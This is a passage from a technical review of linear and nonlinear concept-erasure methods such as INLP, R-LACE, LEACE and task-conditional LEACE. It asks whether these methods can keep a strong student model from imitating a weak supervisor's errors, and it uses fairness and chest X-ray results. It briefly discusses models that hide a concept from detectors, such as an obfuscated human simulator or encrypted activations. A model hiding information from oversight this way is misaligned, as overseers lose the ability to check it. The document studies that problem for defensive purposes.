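INLP's guarantee applies to the dataset as a whole. In a set of biographies, for example, gender could be undetectable overall but still detectable among the nurses. Ravfogel and colleagues therefore train each round's classifier on a single profession, chosen at random. Erasing a weak label this way would mean training each round's classifier on only true statements or only false ones, which requires trusted labels.

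### Erasure as a game between a classifier and a projection

*Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues, 2022) chooses all the directions together instead of one after another. In a minimax game, a linear classifier is trained to predict the concept, while a projection that deletes *k* directions from the activations is chosen to maximize the classifier's loss. This resembles gradient reversal, except that the information is hidden only by deleting directions, without retraining the network.

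The search is difficult because the average of two projections is usually not a projection. The method, called R-LACE, also allows such averages, which shrink some directions without deleting them. It then improves the classifier and the projection in small, alternating steps.

The researchers compared R-LACE with INLP on short biographies from the web, each labelled with the subject's gender and profession. They edited the last layer of BERT, a pretrained language model, and then refitted a profession classifier.

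| Edit to BERT's activations | Accuracy on gender | Accuracy on profession |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.3% | 79.1% |
| INLP, 1 direction | 99.0% | 79.1% |
| INLP, 100 directions | 53.2% | 71.9% |
| R-LACE, 1 direction | 52.5% | 78.9% |

R-LACE hid gender from linear classifiers by deleting one direction, which left them about as accurate as always guessing the more common gender (53.5%). INLP had to delete about 100 directions to do the same, and accuracy at predicting professions fell by 7 points.

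Gradient reversal did much worse in the same experiment. Its adversaries fell to nearly chance accuracy at predicting gender during training, but new classifiers trained afterward on the activations recovered gender more than 99% of the time.

### When linear classifiers can't find a concept

The R-LACE paper proves that, for linear regression, the direction to delete is the covariance between the activations and the concept. INLP generally deletes a different direction first. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, show that covariance also settles the matter for classification. They prove that these conditions are equivalent:

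- No linear classifier predicts the concept with a lower average loss than the best constant guess, for any convex loss. This is linear guardedness.
- The average activations are the same for every class of the concept.
- Every activation has zero covariance with the concept.

A loss is convex if the loss at the average of several predictions is never higher than the average of their losses. Cross-entropy and squared loss are both convex.

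The last two conditions are closely related. If a fraction *p* of examples have the concept, then

covariance = p(1 − p) × (average activation with the concept − average without it)

For instance, if an activation averages 2 on supervisor A's errors and 1 on its correct labels, its covariance with *e* is 0.2 × 0.8 × 1, or 0.16. The covariance is zero only when the two averages are equal.

The proof that equal averages imply linear guardedness uses Jensen's inequality, the general form of the convexity property. Suppose we replace each example's activations with the average for its class. Any linear classifier's output on that average equals its average output on the class, so by Jensen's inequality, the replacement can't raise its average loss. If every class has the same average, the classifier now receives the same input every time and makes a constant guess. Its original loss was therefore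 at least as high as that of the best constant guess.

The converse can be proved by making small changes to the classifier's weights, starting from the best constant guess. For a concept with two classes and cross-entropy loss, the slope of the loss with respect to each weight at that point is minus the covariance between the concept and the activation the weight multiplies. If any of these covariances isn't zero, a small change to that weight lowers the loss, so some linear classifier does better than the constant guess.

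The theorem is about loss, so it doesn't rule out an accurate linear classifier. Suppose an activation is always 0 when the supervisor's label is correct. When the label is wrong, the activation is 1 in 90% of cases and −9 in the other 10%. Both averages are 0, so the activation satisfies the theorem's conditions, but a threshold at 0.5 catches 90% of the errors with no false alarms. A classifier trained with cross-entropy would not find this threshold, because the few examples at −9 cancel out the rest. Haghighatkhah and colleagues describe the same weakness in their own projection, since outliers can pull an average away from most of the data.

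### The LEACE formula

Many edits satisfy these conditions, including setting every activation to zero. Least-squares concept erasure, or LEACE, is the one that changes the activations least, measured by the average squared distance between the old and new values. The formula is

r(x) = x − T⁻¹PT(x − μ)

where μ is the average of the activations, T is a matrix that whitens them, P is a projection, and T⁻¹ reverses the whitening. LEACE applies these in three steps:

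1. Whiten. Subtract the average, then rescale and mix the activations so that each has a variance of 1 and none are correlated with each other.
2. Project. Find the part of the whitened activations that lies along the directions that covary with the concept.
3. Unwhiten. Convert that part back to the original scale and subtract it from the activations.

LEACE only requires computing averages and covariances, with no training loop, and Belrose and colleagues report that it runs about a hundred times faster than R-LACE. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that LEACE deletes at most one whitened direction for a concept with two values, because there is only one difference between class averages.

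Whitening matters when activations are correlated with each other. In an example with two features, *a* and *b* each have mean 0 and variance 1, their correlation is 0.6, and only *a* covaries with the concept. After the edit, neither feature can contain any of *a*, so both must be multiples of *b*. LEACE leaves *b* alone and replaces *a* with its best approximation, 0.6*b*. The average squared change is 1 − 0.6², or 0.64. An orthogonal projection deletes the direction of the covariance, which sets *a* to 0 and makes the average squared change 1.

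The smaller change helps if the rest of the network stays fixed, because a later layer that relied on *a* now receives 0.6*b*, which preserves some of what *a* and *b* had in common. But a new classifier gains nothing, because both edits leave it only *b*. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) proves in general that if two projections delete the same directions, a linear classifier refit without regularization makes the same predictions after either one. LEACE may therefore have little advantage over a cruder projection for a student whose last layer continues to train on weak labels.

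### Why LEACE can miss a supervisor's errors

Supervisor A, which mislabels true and false statements with double negatives equally often, reveals a serious gap in the guarantee. Suppose one of the student's activations holds the true label *y* and another holds the weak label *w*, both coded as +1 for "true" and −1 for "false".

| Statements | *y* | *w* | *y* × *w* | *e* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | +1 | +1 | +1 | 0 |
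| 400 | −1 | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| 100 | +1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| 100 | −1 | +1 | −1 | 1 |

The activations *y* and *w* both average 0 on the supervisor's errors and also on its correct labels. Both therefore have zero covariance with *e*, so LEACE changes nothing. But *e* is 1 exactly when the product of the two activations is −1, so any network that can multiply them can identify every error. The student's final layer can imitate the supervisor on all 1,000 statements without computing the product, by outputting *w*.

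If a third activation marks double negatives, LEACE will replace it with a constant, but the student can still copy *w*. Erasing *e* would hinder imitation only at a layer where the student has already computed *y* and marked the double negatives but hasn't yet combined the two into *w*, and a given student may have no such layer.

*Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) uses a similar arrangement to study what a classifier's answers reveal after erasure. Its examples form four clusters, one in each quadrant of a plane, and diagonally opposite clusters belong to the same class. A linear classifier can't separate the classes, but a classifier with four possible answers can identify the quadrant, which reveals the class. The paper proves that, under certain assumptions about the classifiers involved, a classifier with only two possible answers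 can't leak the erased concept this way.

That result offers little protection against imitation. A student that chooses between two answers by copying supervisor A repeats every error, but its answers alone give no information about *e*. The result also wouldn't cover a language model, which chooses among thousands of possible tokens rather than two answers.

If LEACE erases *w* instead of *e*, a linear classifier trained on trusted labels could still recover the true label. With supervisor A, the correlation between *y* and *w* is 0.6, so LEACE sets the activation that held *w* to 0 and changes the one that held *y* to *y* − 0.6*w*. This value is 0.4 or −0.4 where the supervisor is right and 1.6 or −1.6 where it is wrong, and its sign always matches the true label. A linear classifier trained on the weak labels would learn only a constant guess, because LEACE has made those labels linearly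 unpredictable. A nonlinear classifier could recover *w* exactly by taking the sign of the value and flipping it wherever the absolute value is 1.6.

### How many trusted labels LEACE needs

Whitening needs no labels, but finding the direction to delete does. Every weakly labeled example can be used to find it when the concept is *w*, but only trusted examples can be used when the concept is *e*, and a small trusted set may not be enough.

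Suppose a layer has 4,096 activations and we have 50 trusted statements, 10 of them supervisor errors. After whitening, the true difference between the average activations on errors and on correct labels has a length of at most 2.5. Sampling noise adds about 0.35 to each activation's difference, for a total length of about 23. The estimated direction is therefore almost random, and deleting it leaves nearly all the linear information about *e* in place. We would need about 4,096 trusted labels, one for each activation, to reduce the noise to the largest possible length of the true difference. Limiting the search to a few directions chosen without labels would reduce this number, but could miss the right direction.

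The concept can also be too broad. In the mind-blindness proposal, a detector tries to predict all the activations of a separate network that simulates the supervisor. We could apply LEACE to those activations as a concept with many continuous dimensions, and the guarantee would then cover linear predictions under squared loss. *Shared Canonical Component Removal Beyond Expert Views* (2026) describes how LEACE can erase everything in the edited model's activations. This happens if the matrix of covariances between the two sets of activations is invertible, meaning that every direction in the edited model covaries with something in the simulating network, even if some of the covariances are small.

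### Tests on biographies

Belrose and colleagues used LEACE to erase gender from BERT's representations of the same kind of biographies. Logistic regression, a linear classifier, could then predict gender no better than chance. An existing classifier's accuracy at predicting professions fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%.

They also measured how unequally the classifier treated men and women by comparing its true-positive rates, the shares of men and of women in each profession whom it identified correctly. The edit reduced the root mean square of the gap across professions from 0.198 to 0.084. It also reduced the correlation between a profession's gap and its share of women from 0.867 to 0.392.

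When the researchers refitted the classifier to the edited activations, accuracy rose to 78.1%, but the gap grew to 0.158. Much of the bias had returned, even though a linear classifier still could not detect gender across the whole dataset. One likely reason is that the edit equalizes the average activations of men and women overall, but not within each profession.

Refitting could be more harmful with a weak supervisor. The biographies had correct profession labels, so the classifier gained from gender only to the extent that gender helped predict the right profession. A student refitted on weak labels gains from every supervisor error it can still predict.

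### Tests on parts of speech

Researchers can also use erasure to test whether a model uses a concept, by measuring how much worse the model does without it. But this works only if the edit removes little else. Earlier researchers had used INLP to remove information about parts of speech, such as "noun" and "verb", from BERT. Belrose and colleagues repeated the experiment with 18 parts of speech, editing one layer at a time and testing how well BERT still filled in missing words.

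After INLP removed 360 dimensions in 20 rounds, a linear classifier could still predict parts of speech better than by always guessing the most common one. After LEACE removed just 17 dimensions, one fewer than the number of categories, it no longer could. INLP did the most damage at layer 6, while LEACE had only mild effects until layer 8 and did the most damage at layer 11. If we used INLP on a student and its agreement with its supervisor changed, we couldn't tell whether the cause was the lost information about the supervisor or the hundreds of other dimensions removed with it.

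Because LEACE removes so little, Belrose and colleagues could apply it at every layer, a procedure they call concept scrubbing. They fit LEACE to the first layer's activations, edit them, pass the edited activations to the next layer, and repeat. Fitting every layer in advance on the unedited model wouldn't work, because each edit changes the activations that later layers receive.

They scrubbed part-of-speech information from language models in the LLaMA and Pythia families and measured how well the models predicted text. The table gives the loss in bits per byte, where lower is better. The orthogonal eraser is spectral attribute removal (SAL), which deletes the same kind of information without whitening.

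| Edit at every layer | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 30B | Pythia 160M | Pythia 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| Random directions, same number | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.99 | 0.63 |
| LEACE | 1.73 | 1.96 | 2.79 | 3.20 |
| Orthogonal eraser (SAL) | 3.24 | 3.16 | 3.53 | 4.69 |

Deleting random directions did almost no harm, so the models evidently rely on linear information about parts of speech. The orthogonal eraser did more damage than LEACE in every model, which Belrose and colleagues think is because it also removes other useful features. LEACE's smaller edit matters here because the rest of each network stayed frozen.

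But even LEACE left the models badly impaired. A predictor that uses only token frequencies would have a loss of 2.90 on the LLaMA data and 2.66 on the Pythia data, and the scrubbed 12-billion-parameter Pythia did worse than this baseline. Parts of speech are central to language, and a supervisor's blind spot might be much easier to remove. However, the features that reveal the blind spot may also be central, since a student has to recognize negation to understand a sentence. Belrose and colleagues call for tests on narrower concepts.

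At some layers, scrubbing with LEACE also made the activations grow until the model produced invalid numbers. LEACE's projection, unlike an orthogonal one, can increase the overall size of an example's activations. The researchers fixed this by blending LEACE with the orthogonal eraser until the total variance was no higher than before. Any such blend still leaves zero covariance with the concept, so the guarantee holds.

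### Newer linear erasers

LEACE doesn't account for the task, so it can delete directions that help with it. SPLICE, a method from Holstege and colleagues, keeps LEACE's constraint that the edited activations have zero covariance with the concept, and adds a second, that their covariance with the task label stay exactly the same. It makes the smallest change that meets both constraints.

One test compared two erasure methods, LEACE and SPLICE, on Llama models with prompts that mention professions. Some professions are male or female only by stereotype, such as "plumber", and others by definition, such as "waitress". The aim was to remove the effect of the stereotype while keeping that of the definition. In Llama 2 7B, the factor by which the stereotype raised the odds of "he" over "she" fell from 3.59 to about 0.8 with either method. The factor for the definition fell from 15.71 to 12.14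 with LEACE but rose to 24.27 with SPLICE. In Llama 3 8B, the factor for the definition fell from 19.02 to 7.68 with LEACE and to 13.43 with SPLICE. SPLICE preserved more of the factual information than LEACE, but it didn't keep the model's use of that information constant.

SPLICE would need trusted labels to protect the true label in a student, because it has to estimate the covariance between that label and the activations. It also sometimes fails in middle layers, where keeping the covariance can require large changes to the activations.

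Another extension connects erasure with activation steering, which changes a model's behaviour by editing its activations as it runs. A common way to steer a model away from a concept is to delete the direction between its average activations with and without the concept. In *MidSteer*, Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026) prove that this deletion is identical to LEACE when the activations average zero, have equal variances and are uncorrelated. They also derive a version that reverses the activations' covariance with a concept instead of removing it. Neither method would affect the student that holds *y* and *w* separately, because its activations have no covariance with *e*.

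*Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (Pont and Garth, 2026) first trains a transformation of the activations that separates the unwanted concept from the information needed for the task, then applies an existing eraser. On average, this raised accuracy by 21.89 points in the group where the classifier did worst, with about as much of the concept still detectable. With a weak supervisor, the worst group might be true statements with double negatives, and measuring accuracy on it would require trusted labels.

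### Nonlinear adversaries

These methods all control covariance, so a nonlinear classifier may still recover the concept. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no practical edit can stop every nonlinear adversary without destroying useful information, unless we know in detail how the data were generated. They suspect that erasing a concept is at least as hard as extracting it. In the worst case, the activations could hold the concept encrypted, and an eraser would have to break the encryption to know what to remove. The Alignment Research Center's obfuscated human simulator poses the same problem for a trained detector.

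The conjecture does not rule out methods that stop particular nonlinear classifiers from recovering the concept, or methods that rely on assumptions about the data. Recent attempts include *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026), Avitan and Goldberg's *MANCE* (2026), and *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026). The last offers guarantees under stated conditions on the population of examples.

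## Theorems and tests when supervisor errors correlate with the true answer

Supervisor B makes all 200 of its mistakes on true statements, so knowing whether a statement is true helps predict whether B mislabelled it. Training a student to discard information about B's errors therefore also pushes it to discard information about the truth. Researchers in fairness and privacy have studied this problem closely, because properties such as gender or past medical treatment often correlate with the answer a model should give.

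### How probes pick up the true answer

INLP and gradient reversal both depend on a probe to locate the unwanted concept. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proves that such a probe can also use features of the task, even when the concept's own features are enough to predict it perfectly. The proof covers linear classifiers that maximize the margin, the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest example. Logistic regression approaches the same solution with enough training on separable data.

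Suppose that one activation, *c*, is positive when the supervisor errs and negative when it doesn't, while another, *t*, is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones. The supervisor errs mostly on true statements, and there are four kinds of example:

| Example | *c* | *t* | *c* after one round of INLP | *t* after one round of INLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error on a true statement (common) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
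| Correct label on a false statement (common) | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Error on a false statement (rare) | 3 | −1 | 2 | −2 |
| Correct label on a true statement (rare) | −3 | 1 | −2 | 2 |

A probe that uses only *c* separates errors from correct labels with a margin of 1, but a probe that adds *c* and *t* separates them with a margin of 1.41, so training selects the second probe. INLP then deletes the direction in which *c* and *t* increase together. This makes the two common kinds of example identical, although one is true and the other false. The new value of *t* also depends on whether the supervisor erred, which it didn't before. A second round deletes the remaining direction and leaves nothing. Deleting *c* alone would have removed the concept in one round and left *t* intact.

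Kumar and colleagues prove a similar result for adversaries. Suppose that a network passes a single number, *t*, to both the task classifier and the adversary, and that *t* contains nothing about the concept beyond what the answer reveals. Adding a small multiple of *c* to *t* may not change its sign on any example. An adversary that guesses from the sign is then exactly as accurate as before, so it can stay at chance while the task classifier uses the concept. Training can lead to this mixture because it moves the hardest examples further from the task classifier's boundary. An adversary scored on its probabilities would sometimes detect the change, but under further assumptions the mixture scores better even on the combined objective of the network and its adversary.

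### Tests as the correlation rises

These proofs assume fixed activations that represent the concept and the task separately. Kumar and colleagues dropped those assumptions in experiments on three real datasets and one synthetic dataset. In the MultiNLI dataset, the task was to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, and the concept was the presence of negation words such as "no" and "never". In two sets of tweets, the concepts were the author's gender and race. The researchers varied κ, the share of examples on which the concept and task labels agree, from 0.5 (no correlation) to nearly 1.

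They first trained classifiers on examples that all had the same concept value, so the classifiers didn't use the concept. A good eraser should not affect such a classifier. But for every κ above 0.5, INLP eventually reduced accuracy to chance on MultiNLI and to below 60% on both sets of tweets. On the synthetic data, accuracy fell to 50% at every κ, and fell faster at higher κ.

Stopping early didn't solve the problem. On the synthetic data, where the concept was sentence length, the researchers could change the length and measure how the prediction changed. With κ at 0.8, by the time the classifier's accuracy first dropped, INLP had made it depend on length, and changing the length shifted the predicted probability by about 25 percentage points. When they retrained the final classifier after every round, the damage was smaller, but accuracy still fell by more than 20% at κ above 0.8.

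Gradient reversal did little better. The researchers tried strengths up to 2 and chose the most effective. They measured a classifier's reliance on the concept by how much accuracy it lost on examples that break the correlation, such as contradictions without negation words. The method reduced this reliance on MultiNLI without eliminating it, and made no significant difference on the tweets. When applied to a classifier that ignored the concept, it made the classifier start using the concept.

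In the MultiNLI runs, a probe's accuracy at detecting negation stopped falling at around κ, the accuracy with which the task answer alone predicts negation. Completely removing the negation concept would also leave the probe's accuracy at around κ, so this accuracy can't show whether removal succeeded.

The same check would work for weak supervision. Researchers could train a copy of the student on true labels, apply the penalty, and see whether the copy starts to repeat the supervisor's errors. If it does, the penalty is unlikely to fix a student that already imitates the supervisor.

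### Two kinds of linear erasure that conflict

LEACE doesn't train a probe, so it avoids the problem that the tilted direction causes for INLP. But *Erasing the Wrong Thing* proves that any eraser, including LEACE, faces a conflict between two requirements. Overall linear guardedness requires the average activations to be the same on the supervisor's errors as on its correct labels. A second possible requirement is that these averages match separately among true statements and among false ones. If errors correlate with the truth, activations that meet both requirements contain no linear information about the truth.

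The proof is short. Let a₁ be the average activation on true statements and a₀ the average on false ones. If errors make no difference among statements with the same true label, then a₁ and a₀ are also the averages on the errors within each group. The overall average on errors is therefore a mixture of a₁ and a₀, and so is the overall average on correct labels. Subtracting one mixture from the other gives

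average on errors − average on correct labels = [P(y=1|e=1) − P(y=1|e=0)] × (a₁ − a₀)

Overall guardedness requires the left side to be zero. The bracket isn't zero when errors correlate with the truth, so a₁ must equal a₀. By the LEACE theorem, no linear classifier can then predict the true label better than a constant guess.

For supervisor B, P(y=1|e=1) is 1, because all of B's errors are on true statements. B's 800 correct labels include 300 on true statements, so P(y=1|e=0) is 0.375 and the bracket is 0.625. The published theorem assumes that all four combinations of truth and error occur. B violates this assumption because it never mislabels a false statement, but the derivation above still holds because the missing group has no weight in either average.

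If a student's only relevant activation holds the true label, coded as +1 or −1, the activation averages 1 on B's errors and −0.25 on B's correct labels. LEACE deletes the activation because these averages differ, so the student can no longer tell true from false.

The outcome is different if another activation holds the weak label *w*. LEACE then changes the activation that held *y* as follows, and the one that held *w* to the same values minus 0.4:

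| Statements | *y* | *w* | *e* | *y* activation after LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | +1 | +1 | 0 | 1.25 |
| 200 | +1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| 500 | −1 | −1 | 0 | −0.75 |

The average is now 0 on both errors and correct labels, so LEACE has hidden *e* from linear classifiers. But a linear classifier with a threshold between 0 and 1.25 still reproduces all of B's labels, including the errors, and training the student on those labels would find this classifier.

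The edit has also made the true answer harder to recover. A linear regression could explain all the variation in *y* before the edit and only 75% afterwards. Pont and Garth use a similar measure, the relative fall in how well a probe recovers one concept after LEACE removes another. Here it would be 0.25. Anyone with trusted labels could calculate it before deciding whether to erase.

Methods that protect the task face the same conflict. SPLINCE, the method from Holstege and colleagues described earlier as SPLICE, preserves the linear signal about the true label, so it must leave some linear information about the concept in at least one of the two groups. Nonlinear erasers that make activations fully independent of the concept have a similar problem. If the activations still carry information about the true label, anyone who knows that label can learn something about the concept from them.

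### Imputation and conditional leakage

The conflict arises because two sources of information about errors look the same from outside. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* distinguishes imputation, which is what the true label alone reveals about the concept, from conditional leakage, which is what the activations reveal beyond that. A truthful student under supervisor B permits imputation because its answers are the true labels. Only conditional leakage can help a student imitate B.

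A common score for probes is AUROC, the chance that the probe ranks a randomly chosen error above a randomly chosen correct label, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5. Someone who knows only the true labels can reach

0.5 + |P(y=1|e=1) − P(y=1|e=0)| / 2

which is 0.81 for supervisor B. A probe that detects B's errors with an AUROC of 0.81 is therefore no evidence against a student. A higher score does show conditional leakage, but a lower one doesn't rule it out, since erasure can scramble the information about the truth while leaving differences among true statements. To test for conditional leakage, researchers have to measure AUROC separately among true statements and among false ones.

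### Task-conditional LEACE

The paper's remedy is task-conditional LEACE, which changes what LEACE removes. It finds the direction in which activations covary with the concept among examples with one task label, then does the same for the other label. It deletes both directions with the smallest possible change to the activations, preserving the difference between the two task labels as far as possible. Fitting it requires examples with both labels, but the resulting single formula applies to new activations without labels.

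This edit works perfectly for supervisor B when one activation holds *y* and another holds *w*. Among true statements, only the *w* activation differs between errors and correct labels, so the edit leaves *y* unchanged and replaces *w* with its best linear prediction from *y*. A final layer refitted on B's labels can then use only the truth. It would give "true" a probability of 60% on true statements and 0% on false ones, like the truthful student in the earlier calculation.

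Task-conditional LEACE also works on supervisor A's errors, which ordinary LEACE missed. These errors lower *w* among true statements and raise it among false ones. The effects cancel overall but not within each group, so the task-conditional edit detects them. It again keeps *y* and reduces *w* to a multiple of *y*.

Both examples depend on the student having a separate activation for the truth. The guarantee also still covers only linear information, so a student that spreads its mark for double negatives over two activations, each uninformative alone, would keep the mark.

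### Tests on faces and chest X-rays

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* compares the two methods on 85 pairs of attributes, such as smiling and high cheekbones, from CelebA, a set of about 200,000 celebrity photographs. In each pair, one attribute is the task and the other is the concept to erase. The activations come from four image models.

After LEACE, a linear probe scored exactly 0.5 on the data used to fit the eraser, as the theorem guarantees. On new photographs, linear probes scored 0.54 to 0.55 and small neural networks 0.86 to 0.90. Attackers given the task label scored 0.86 to 0.90 among photographs with the same label, depending on the image model. By that measure, LEACE left at least 91.5% of the conditional leakage in place.

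Task-conditional LEACE did less damage to the task when the two attributes were strongly associated. The damage affects comparisons between photographs that differ in both attributes, and it was about two thirds smaller with the new method in the most strongly associated third of attribute pairs. Across all 85 pairs, most of which were only weakly associated, the improvement wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

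The chest X-rays are closer to supervisor B. The task was to detect pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, in 19,237 images from a hospital in New Zealand. The concept was the presence of a chest tube, which treats the condition and so reveals a patient's history. About 88% of images with a tube showed pneumothorax, compared with 11% of those without one. That difference of 0.77 is somewhat larger than B's 0.625.

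The scores below are AUROCs for activations from RAD-DINO, a model trained on chest X-rays:

| Test | No erasure | LEACE | Task-conditional LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting pneumothorax, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Detecting pneumothorax, small neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Detecting tubes, diagnosis unknown | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Detecting tubes within the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
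| Detecting tubes within the same diagnosis, linear attacker only | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |

LEACE lowered the linear classifier's score by 0.176, while the task-conditional version lowered it by only 0.042 and left about the same conditional leakage. Testing for tubes without accounting for the diagnosis would have suggested that the task-conditional version, the better eraser, leaked more. An attacker using the diagnosis alone scores 0.886, so both erasers would also have passed a test based only on whether an attacker could beat that figure.

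Neither method hid the tubes from neural networks. The linear attacker also succeeded against task-conditional LEACE, because the fitting data had only about 100 images with a tube but no pneumothorax, too few to estimate a direction precisely among 768 activations. When the researchers fitted the erasers to the same images they attacked, the linear attacker fell to chance within each diagnosis after task-conditional LEACE (0.502 and 0.483), but not after LEACE (0.564 and 0.530).

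A cruder defense predicts each image's activations from whether the image shows a tube, then subtracts the prediction. This backfired, raising a neural network's score for detecting tubes among images with the same diagnosis by 0.07 to 0.14 in the three models tested. Subtracting a supervisor's average effect from a student's activations could likewise make the supervisor's errors easier to detect from those activations.

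These tests measure what attackers can read and how well classifiers perform with correct task labels. They don't measure what a classifier learns from labels that contain the errors. With those labels, any remaining conditional leakage also lowers the training loss.

### Adversaries that receive the true label

The same distinction between overall and conditional information applies to adversaries. *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning* (Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell, 2018) trains an adversary to predict a protected attribute, such as sex, from a model's output. If the adversary receives only the output, the training enforces demographic parity, meaning that the output is independent of the attribute. If it also receives the true label, the training enforces equalized odds, which requires that independence only among people with the same true label.

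For a weak supervisor, the attribute is the error indicator *e*, and equalized odds is the condition that separated the truthful student from the imitator in the earlier calculation. A constant answer also satisfies equalized odds, so the loss on the weak labels is still needed to make the student informative.

Zhang and colleagues prove that the output satisfies equalized odds if the best possible adversary does no better than it would from the true label alone. With supervisor B, the true label leaves 0.485 bits of uncertainty about *e*. An ideal adversary's loss should therefore be 0.485 bits against the truthful student and zero against the imitator.

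Their training rule also differs from plain gradient reversal. If *g* is the gradient of the task loss and *h* the gradient of the adversary's loss, the model moves against

*g* − (the part of *g* that lies along *h*) − α*h*

where α sets the strength of the penalty. Removing the part of *g* along *h* prevents the task loss from helping the adversary. This could be valuable with weak labels, whose gradient rewards the student for learning the supervisor's errors. Plain gradient reversal has to outweigh that reward, which is why λ had to exceed 1 in the earlier calculation. With this rule, any α above zero makes each sufficiently small step raise the current adversary's loss. But that doesn't guarantee that training converges, and an adversary that overlooks a disguised signal gives no useful gradient to remove.

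They tested the method on census records, training a model to predict whether people earned more than $50,000 without revealing their sex. The gap between men's and women's false-positive rates fell from 6.7 percentage points to 0.5, and the gap in false-negative rates from 8.3 to 1.1. Accuracy fell from 86.0% to 84.5%. The false-positive gap narrowed partly because the rate for women rose from 2.5% to 6.5%.

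Until the researchers made α increase during training, the models often ended up closer to demographic parity than to equalized odds. With supervisor B, this would be harmful, because a penalty that ignores the true label is twice as high for the truthful student as for the imitator.

### When causal structure favors one condition

Whether to condition on the true label can also depend on how the data arose. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, start from what we want a model to do when an irrelevant feature changes. A model is counterfactually invariant to a feature if its prediction would stay the same had that feature been different and everything else been left alone. Testing this directly requires altered versions of the inputs, so they derive which kind of independence an invariant model must show in ordinary data:

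- If the label causes the text, as a reviewer's opinion of a film causes the words of the review, the prediction must be independent of the feature given the label.
- If the text causes the label, as a product review's content causes readers to vote it helpful, and a shared cause links the feature to the label, the prediction must be independent of the feature overall.
- If the text causes the label and the link comes only from how people selected the data, the prediction must be independent of the feature given the label. This case also requires that the feature play no real part in determining the label.

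Veitch and colleagues warn that the two kinds of independence generally conflict, and that enforcing the wrong one may fail to produce invariance or may discard useful information.

We can't apply this directly to *e*, because an error results from the text and the supervisor's habits and isn't a feature someone could edit. But we can apply it to whatever triggers the error, such as a double negative. A statement's content determines whether it is true, so the text causes the label. A shared cause seems impossible here, because it would have to influence the truth by some route other than the content. If double negatives are more common among true statements, selection is the more likely explanation, and the argument supports conditioning on the true label.

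If the trigger is unrelated to the truth, a truthful student satisfies both conditions, and overall independence is attractive because it needs no true labels. Whether penalizing violations of it detects imitation depends on the supervisor. Suppose 40% of false statements are unfamiliar to supervisor B, as are 40% of true ones. The imitator never calls an unfamiliar statement true, so its answers carry 0.28 bits about unfamiliarity, while the truthful student's carry none. Penalizing this information would make the truthful student beat the imitator once λ exceeds about 1.7. This penalty fails with supervisor A, because the imitator calls half of all statements true whether or not they contain double negatives.

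Passing the test doesn't establish invariance either. *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (Fawkes and Evans, 2023) shows that conditional independence implies nothing about how close a model is to being counterfactually invariant.

People can test invariance directly by editing the trigger for the supervisor's errors and checking whether the student's answer changes. "Copper conducts electricity" and "It is not false that copper conducts electricity" should receive the same answer, but an imitator of supervisor A gives different ones. Training the student to answer such pairs consistently would require no true labels. Kumar and colleagues recommend edited pairs like these as an alternative to erasing concepts with probes. The method only works if someone knows what misleads the supervisor and can change it without changing the true answer.

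### Why not train on the trusted labels?

Most of the methods that work here need the true label for at least some examples. An obvious objection is that anyone who has true labels could train the student on them without the penalty.

The objection is decisive when there are enough trusted labels to cover the task, and still strong when there are few. On 50 trusted statements, supervisor A would typically make 10 mistakes. If a student has one activation for *y* and another for *w*, the first would match all 50 labels and the second only 40, which is enough to choose between them without erasing anything. Most of the training can still use weak labels. In the experiments by Burns and colleagues, fine-tuning on weak labels made the correct answers easier to recover with linear probes, so someone could train on weak labels first and then refit the last layer on trusted ones.

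A penalty might help when there are too few trusted labels to teach the task but enough to reveal a pattern in the errors. Refitting a last layer with 4,096 weights on 50 labels risks overfitting. An adversary that takes only the student's answer and the true label as input has much less to learn, and the one in the census experiment had just five parameters. Zhang and colleagues also cite earlier work on adversaries that enforce a fairness condition with a very small training sample. The thousands of weak labels could then train the student, while the trusted ones rule out solutions that treat the supervisor's errors differently.

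Even this simple adversary would have little data, with five of A's 10 mistakes on true statements and five on false ones. If a student copied half of A's errors, an estimate of that fraction from five items would have a standard error of 22 percentage points. A sample that small could reveal a student that copied every error, but it could easily miss one that copied only some. Task-conditional LEACE would do even worse, because it would have to estimate each direction from only five errors.

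The penalty might also help in subjects that have no trusted labels. Suppose all the trusted labels are about chemistry, but the supervisor misreads double negatives in every subject. Removing information about its chemistry errors from the student might keep the student from copying its errors in history too. But training directly on the chemistry labels might teach the student to answer questions with double negatives correctly in both subjects.

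Only an experiment that gives every method the same trusted labels could settle this. It should compare the conditional penalty with at least three simpler uses of those labels: adding them to the training data with extra weight, refitting the last layer on them, and using them to decide when to stop training. It should also vary the number of trusted labels from dozens to thousands, and test the students on subjects and kinds of error that the trusted labels don't cover.

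A useful control would apply the same penalty after shuffling the error indicators among statements with the same true label. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* uses a similar shuffle to measure how well attackers score by chance. If the shuffled penalty helped as much as the real one, the benefit would come from general regularization, not from removing information about the supervisor.

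## Reward-model experiments and the choice of what to erase

The number of trusted labels a penalty needs depends on what the penalty is meant to erase. The target could be the error indicator, the supervisor's weak label, everything the supervisor believes, or a suspected cause of its errors, such as a bias toward long, flattering or confident answers.

| Target | Labels needed | Useful information at risk | Errors that survive |
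|---|---|---|---|
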